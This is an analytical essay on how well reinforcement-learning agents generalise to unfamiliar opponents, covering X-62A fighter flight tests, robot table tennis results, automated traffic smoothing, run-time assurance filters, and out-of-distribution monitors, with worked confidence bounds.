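Simulation can reveal only failures that the simulator reproduces. Trials with real vehicles and people add sensor noise, delays and human reactions, but they are expensive, and military programmes publish few of their results. To judge generalisation from such a trial, readers need to know whether the agent was a learned policy, who controlled the other side and how freely that side could move.

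### The X-62A against simulated opponents

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that computer programs can fly. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents trained in simulation flew it in 12 tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Some fought a simulated adversary at long range. Others fought dogfights (combat within visual range) against computer-generated aircraft controlled by other AI agents.

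In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA, the American defence research agency, describes the dogfighting half of these tests, which it ran. The teams varied the starting conditions and the adversaries. They had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. DARPA does not specify these differences or say whether the agents had trained against the same adversaries.

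The teams could also update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours, so the 12 flights were not a zero-shot test of one frozen policy.

The Have Remy project tested transfer from simulation to flight more directly. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. According to Aerospace America, the team hoped that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range of these variations. The best of several dozen agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five controlled the X-62A during about six flights that autumn. The Aviationist reports more than 100 test points, or planned runs of a scenario, in total.

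The missiles were simulated, so the main difference from training was the real aircraft. Participants agreed that the transfer worked, but nobody has published how often the agents escaped. An escape rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

The crews did not recognise some of the agents' manoeuvres as standard ways to evade a missile. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away from the crew, who floated out of their seats. These manoeuvres may have been familiar to the agents, which had trained in billions of simulated missions. The manoeuvres show that training can produce unusual behaviour, but not that an agent can cope when others behave unusually.

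### Flights with crewed aircraft

In 2023, machine-learning agents in the X-62A flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. During these fights, the safety pilots never used the switch that disconnects the AI.

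The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force has not published the number of dogfights or the win rate.

Kohler does not say how freely the F-16 pilots could react to the AI. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, still lists real sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A lacks.

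DARPA's *ACE* states that the dogfight tests continued in 2024. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the AI-controlled aircraft carried the Air Force secretary that May while it pursued a crewed jet. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* now describes mock dogfights by AI systems as routine.

The Have Heat tests of April 2026 used real sensor data. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). In Have Heat, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet trainer, and an AI agent used the data to fly into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Bailey's *USAF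 Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) reports that a pilot flew the T-38.

Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful, and Bailey writes that the aircraft completed 27, but neither defines success or gives the number of attempts, so the 27 may leave out failures. Neither describes how the T-38 flew, and it may have held a straight course, followed a script or tried to escape.

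AI agents have also begun to fly modified F-16s from the operational fleet. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports check flights in June 2026 and flights under AI control from July. DARPA (2026) names no opponent and does not explain how the agent was trained. The agency plans to use these aircraft to test teams of agents in combat beyond visual range.

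| Trial | Agent | Other side | How the other side moved | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Trained in simulation | Simulated aircraft | Under software control | 12 flights, no scores |
| X-62A dogfights, from 2023 | Learned | Crewed F-16 | Not stated | No use of the safety switch in the 2023 fights, no scores |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Trained in randomised simulation | Simulated missile | Under software control | Over 100 test points, no escape rate |
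| Have Heat, April 2026 | Trained in simulation | Crewed T-38 | Not stated | 27 intercepts, attempts not stated |
| Modified F-16s, from July 2026 | Training not described | None named | Not stated | Flights under AI control |

### What 27 successes would establish

Suppose that all 27 intercepts succeeded, that there were no other attempts, and that each had the same independent probability p of failure. The probability of 27 successes in a row is then

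(1 − p)²⁷

This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.105

With 27 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If three failed attempts went unreported, the upper limit would be about 24 per cent.

The intercepts may not have been independent, because those in the same flight shared a crew, weather and sensor condition. In the extreme case where all intercepts in a flight succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent results, and the limit rises to 31 per cent.

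An agent would need 2,995 independent successes without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. At the rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights, that would take almost 900 flights, and the count would have to start again if engineers changed the agent.

The calculation also applies only to encounters like those tested. If the T-38 never turned hard, the 27 intercepts do not bound the failure rate against a target that turns hard.

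### Table tennis against unfamiliar players

Unlike the flight tests, robot table tennis provides scores against people who react freely and try to win. In 2024, D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people it had not played before. The robot learned its strokes in simulation, and *Diff-Muscle* (2026) describes how a high-level controller chose between separate policies for different strokes. The controller also adjusted its choices during a match, so the system could adapt to a new opponent.

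| Opponents | Matches the robot won |
|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% |
| Intermediate players | 55% |
| Advanced players and above | 0% |
| All 29 players | 45% |

The decline combines two effects, since better players are harder to beat and their shots are probably less like those in training. Separating these effects would require equally strong opponents whose shots were familiar to the robot.

A cooperative rally is a much easier test than a competitive match, because a partner who wants the rally to continue tends to avoid the shots that a competitor would look for. The humanoid robot in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls researchers threw to it and kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people.

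In April 2025, Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony's AI laboratory, won three of five matches against elite players but lost both its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that "elite" meant more than ten years of active play and about 20 hours of training a week.

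Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives results for an improved version against eight professionals, each facing Ace for the first time that spring:

| Player and date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Nagao, 17 February | 195 (women) | 100% |
| Shiomi, 26 February | 32 (women) | 75% |
| Ono, 4 March | 296 (men) | 0% |
| Shiomi, 18 March | 32 (women) | 100% |
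| Okano, 18 March | 179 (men) | 100% |
| Kihara, 25 March | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki, 25 March | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Igarashi, 25 March | 211 (men) | 50% |
| Hirano, 21 April | 5 (women) | 100% |

Each percentage rests on only a few matches. The first five rows were internal assessments without external umpires, though under official rules.

The players' rankings are a poor guide to the results. Hirano estimated that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Yet Ace won no match against Ono, whose best ranking is the lowest of the four men, and beat the higher-ranked Okano two weeks later. Ono's style may have been well suited to beating Ace, the robot may have improved between the matches, or the difference may be due to chance.

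Ace's progress since 2025 is only partly evidence of generalisation. Sony AI retrained the policy on shots from its earlier matches, including some against professionals, so professional-level shots were no longer outside the training distribution. It also roughly doubled the size of the policy network, fitted stronger motors and sped up ball detection. Sony AI writes that Ace has to play progressively stronger human players to collect experience of how they play. This suggests training on weaker players' shots was not enough.

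Separately, Sony AI reports that Ace's behaviour in the 2025 matches generalised to some events that were rare and hard to simulate.

The human players were also facing an unfamiliar opponent. Hirano said that it was impossible to use the usual psychological cues or predict where the ball would go. People who study Ace for longer may find weaknesses, as players did with the Go program KataGo. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) suggests that Ace could beat the top-ranked man with more data and training, but acknowledges that high-ranking players' ability to adapt may prevent this. Shiomi showed no sign of catching up in a second session, in which Ace won every match, but one player's results over three weeks are limited evidence.

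### Automated cars behind human drivers

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium drove about 100 automated cars in rush-hour traffic on a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. Most were Nissan Rogues, in which a person steered while a policy trained by reinforcement learning helped to control the speed. Some other cars used hand-designed controllers.

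The learned policy used the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It was trained in simulation, following cars that replayed recordings of people driving on the same motorway. The test put it behind different drivers, but its training had already included stop-and-go traffic.

The policy also chose only the speed and gap settings for the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which followed the car ahead by its own rules. If that car braked unexpectedly, the cruise control or the driver responded. The trial is therefore good evidence that this combination can operate among human drivers, but it provides only weak evidence of how the policy alone would respond to an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The consortium's main results concern traffic flow and fuel use.

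### Safety pilots and run-time assurance

Testing a policy on unfamiliar manoeuvres in a real aircraft is safe only if something else can prevent a crash. Run-time assurance is a separate safety system that monitors the policy and intervenes when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, worked out how such a system might protect a wingman aircraft that is flown by a learned policy and follows a crewed lead aircraft.

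Their proposed flight test, Have Leash, resembles the Norwegian wingman's task. A policy trained with PPO flies the wingman into formation, and three layers of protection watch over it:

1. A filter checks each command for a risk of collision or of leaving the test area. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command.
2. An envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed, g-load and the angle of the wings to the airflow. If one exceeds its limit, the monitor gives control to the safety pilot.
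3. The safety pilot watches the lead aircraft and can take control at any time.

The pilot also has to watch for dangers that the filter does not represent, such as the turbulent wake behind the lead.

The filter must act well before the aircraft reach their minimum separation. If the wingman is approaching from directly behind at a closing speed v and can reduce that speed at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop closing. At 20 metres per second and 2 m/s², this is 100 metres on top of the minimum separation. If the lead also slows at 1 m/s², the closing speed falls at only 1 m/s², and the wingman needs 200 metres.

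Run-time assurance therefore still needs an assumption about the other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues require the system to work for reasonable speeds and turn rates of the lead aircraft, which flies pre-planned manoeuvres with only limited deviations. This assumption is much easier to state and check than the behaviour of a neural network. But the run-time assurance filter only prevents collisions and boundary violations, so the wingman will still fall out of formation if its policy cannot follow a turn.

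Hobbs and colleagues also propose starting with a computer-generated lead, then using one flown by a person in a ground simulator, and only then a real aircraft. The person in the simulator could react freely to the real wingman without risking a collision.

A related safety system has flown on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

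command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began now, and the constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. If h falls below zero, λ stays at 1. With an invented β of 0.01 per foot, the backup has a weight of less than 1 per cent at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero. The pilot keeps almost full control until the aircraft is close to a limit.

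In September 2024, the group tested the system at 14 test points over five flights. In some, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling. In the g-load test, a simpler part of the system capped the pilot's commands, but the measured load still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The simplified aircraft model had predicted no overshoot, so its guarantee held only approximately in flight.

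No AI agent flew in these tests. A person trying to break the limits tests the safety system hard, but an agent might produce commands that a person would not. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a programme in April 2026 put another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested enhanced safety rules for autonomous vehicles, but gives no results.

### Why takeovers count as data

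A safety system that works well can hide a policy's failures. Suppose a wingman makes 100 flights behind a turning lead, with these invented results:

| Intervention | Flights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Formation kept |
| The filter changed at least one command | 30 | Formation kept |
| The safety pilot took over | 10 | Test ended early |

The policy and filter together kept formation in 90 per cent of flights, but the policy is known to have done so without help in only 60 per cent. Its unaided success rate could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent, because it might have recovered without some or all of the interventions. Leaving out the ten takeovers as incomplete tests would give a success rate of 100 per cent for the remaining flights.

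Hobbs and colleagues list an early takeover among the hazards of the test, because it ends the run before the policy has shown what it would do. They want the aircraft to record all inputs and outputs of the policy and the filter, and when the filter is active. Engineers could then recreate the situation in simulation and let the policy continue.

Testers can also have a safety system record when it would have intervened, without giving it control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 test of a conventional automatic wingman in which an automatic collision-avoidance system ran this way while a safety pilot provided the protection. This gives cleaner data on the controller but relies more on the pilot for safety.

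The published flight results contain little of this information. Kohler said that pilots never used the safety switch in the 2023 dogfights, but that statement does not cover automatic interventions. In Have Remy, a run also ended if the agent exceeded a safety limit, and the published accounts do not include the number of runs that ended this way.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could warn the crew, before anything goes wrong, that the policy has entered an unfamiliar situation. A simple check of each input against its training range would flag an unusually fast lead but might miss a gentle turn entirely.

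Hobbs and colleagues propose checking whether the lead's reported position and motion are reasonable. These checks should catch a faulty sensor, but a normal turn would pass them.

A monitor with memory can do better. The Norwegian wingman's lead always flew straight in training, so a change of 3 degrees in one second would be easy to detect as new. Detection is harder when training already included turns and only their order is new. If the lead had made single left and right turns in training, a monitor that compares only two consecutive seconds might not flag a rapid left-right-left sequence. An unfamiliar reaction is even harder to detect, because the monitor has to relate the other aircraft's movement to what the policy did just before.

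The monitoring algorithms tried in Have Remy measured how closely the agents' performance in flight matched their performance in simulation. They can reveal a problem even if every input looks familiar, but the policy's behaviour may already have deteriorated by the time the monitor detects a difference.

False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. One that checks the inputs once per second and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time would raise at least one in 30 per cent of six-minute flights, if the checks were independent:

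1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

A policy may still succeed after a correct alarm. A good sequence monitor would have flagged every turn the Norwegian wingman's lead made, yet the wingman kept formation most of the time. The test would not have shown this if a safety pilot had taken over at each alarm. In a test, it is therefore better to record the alarm and let the policy continue for as long as the run-time assurance can keep the aircraft apart.
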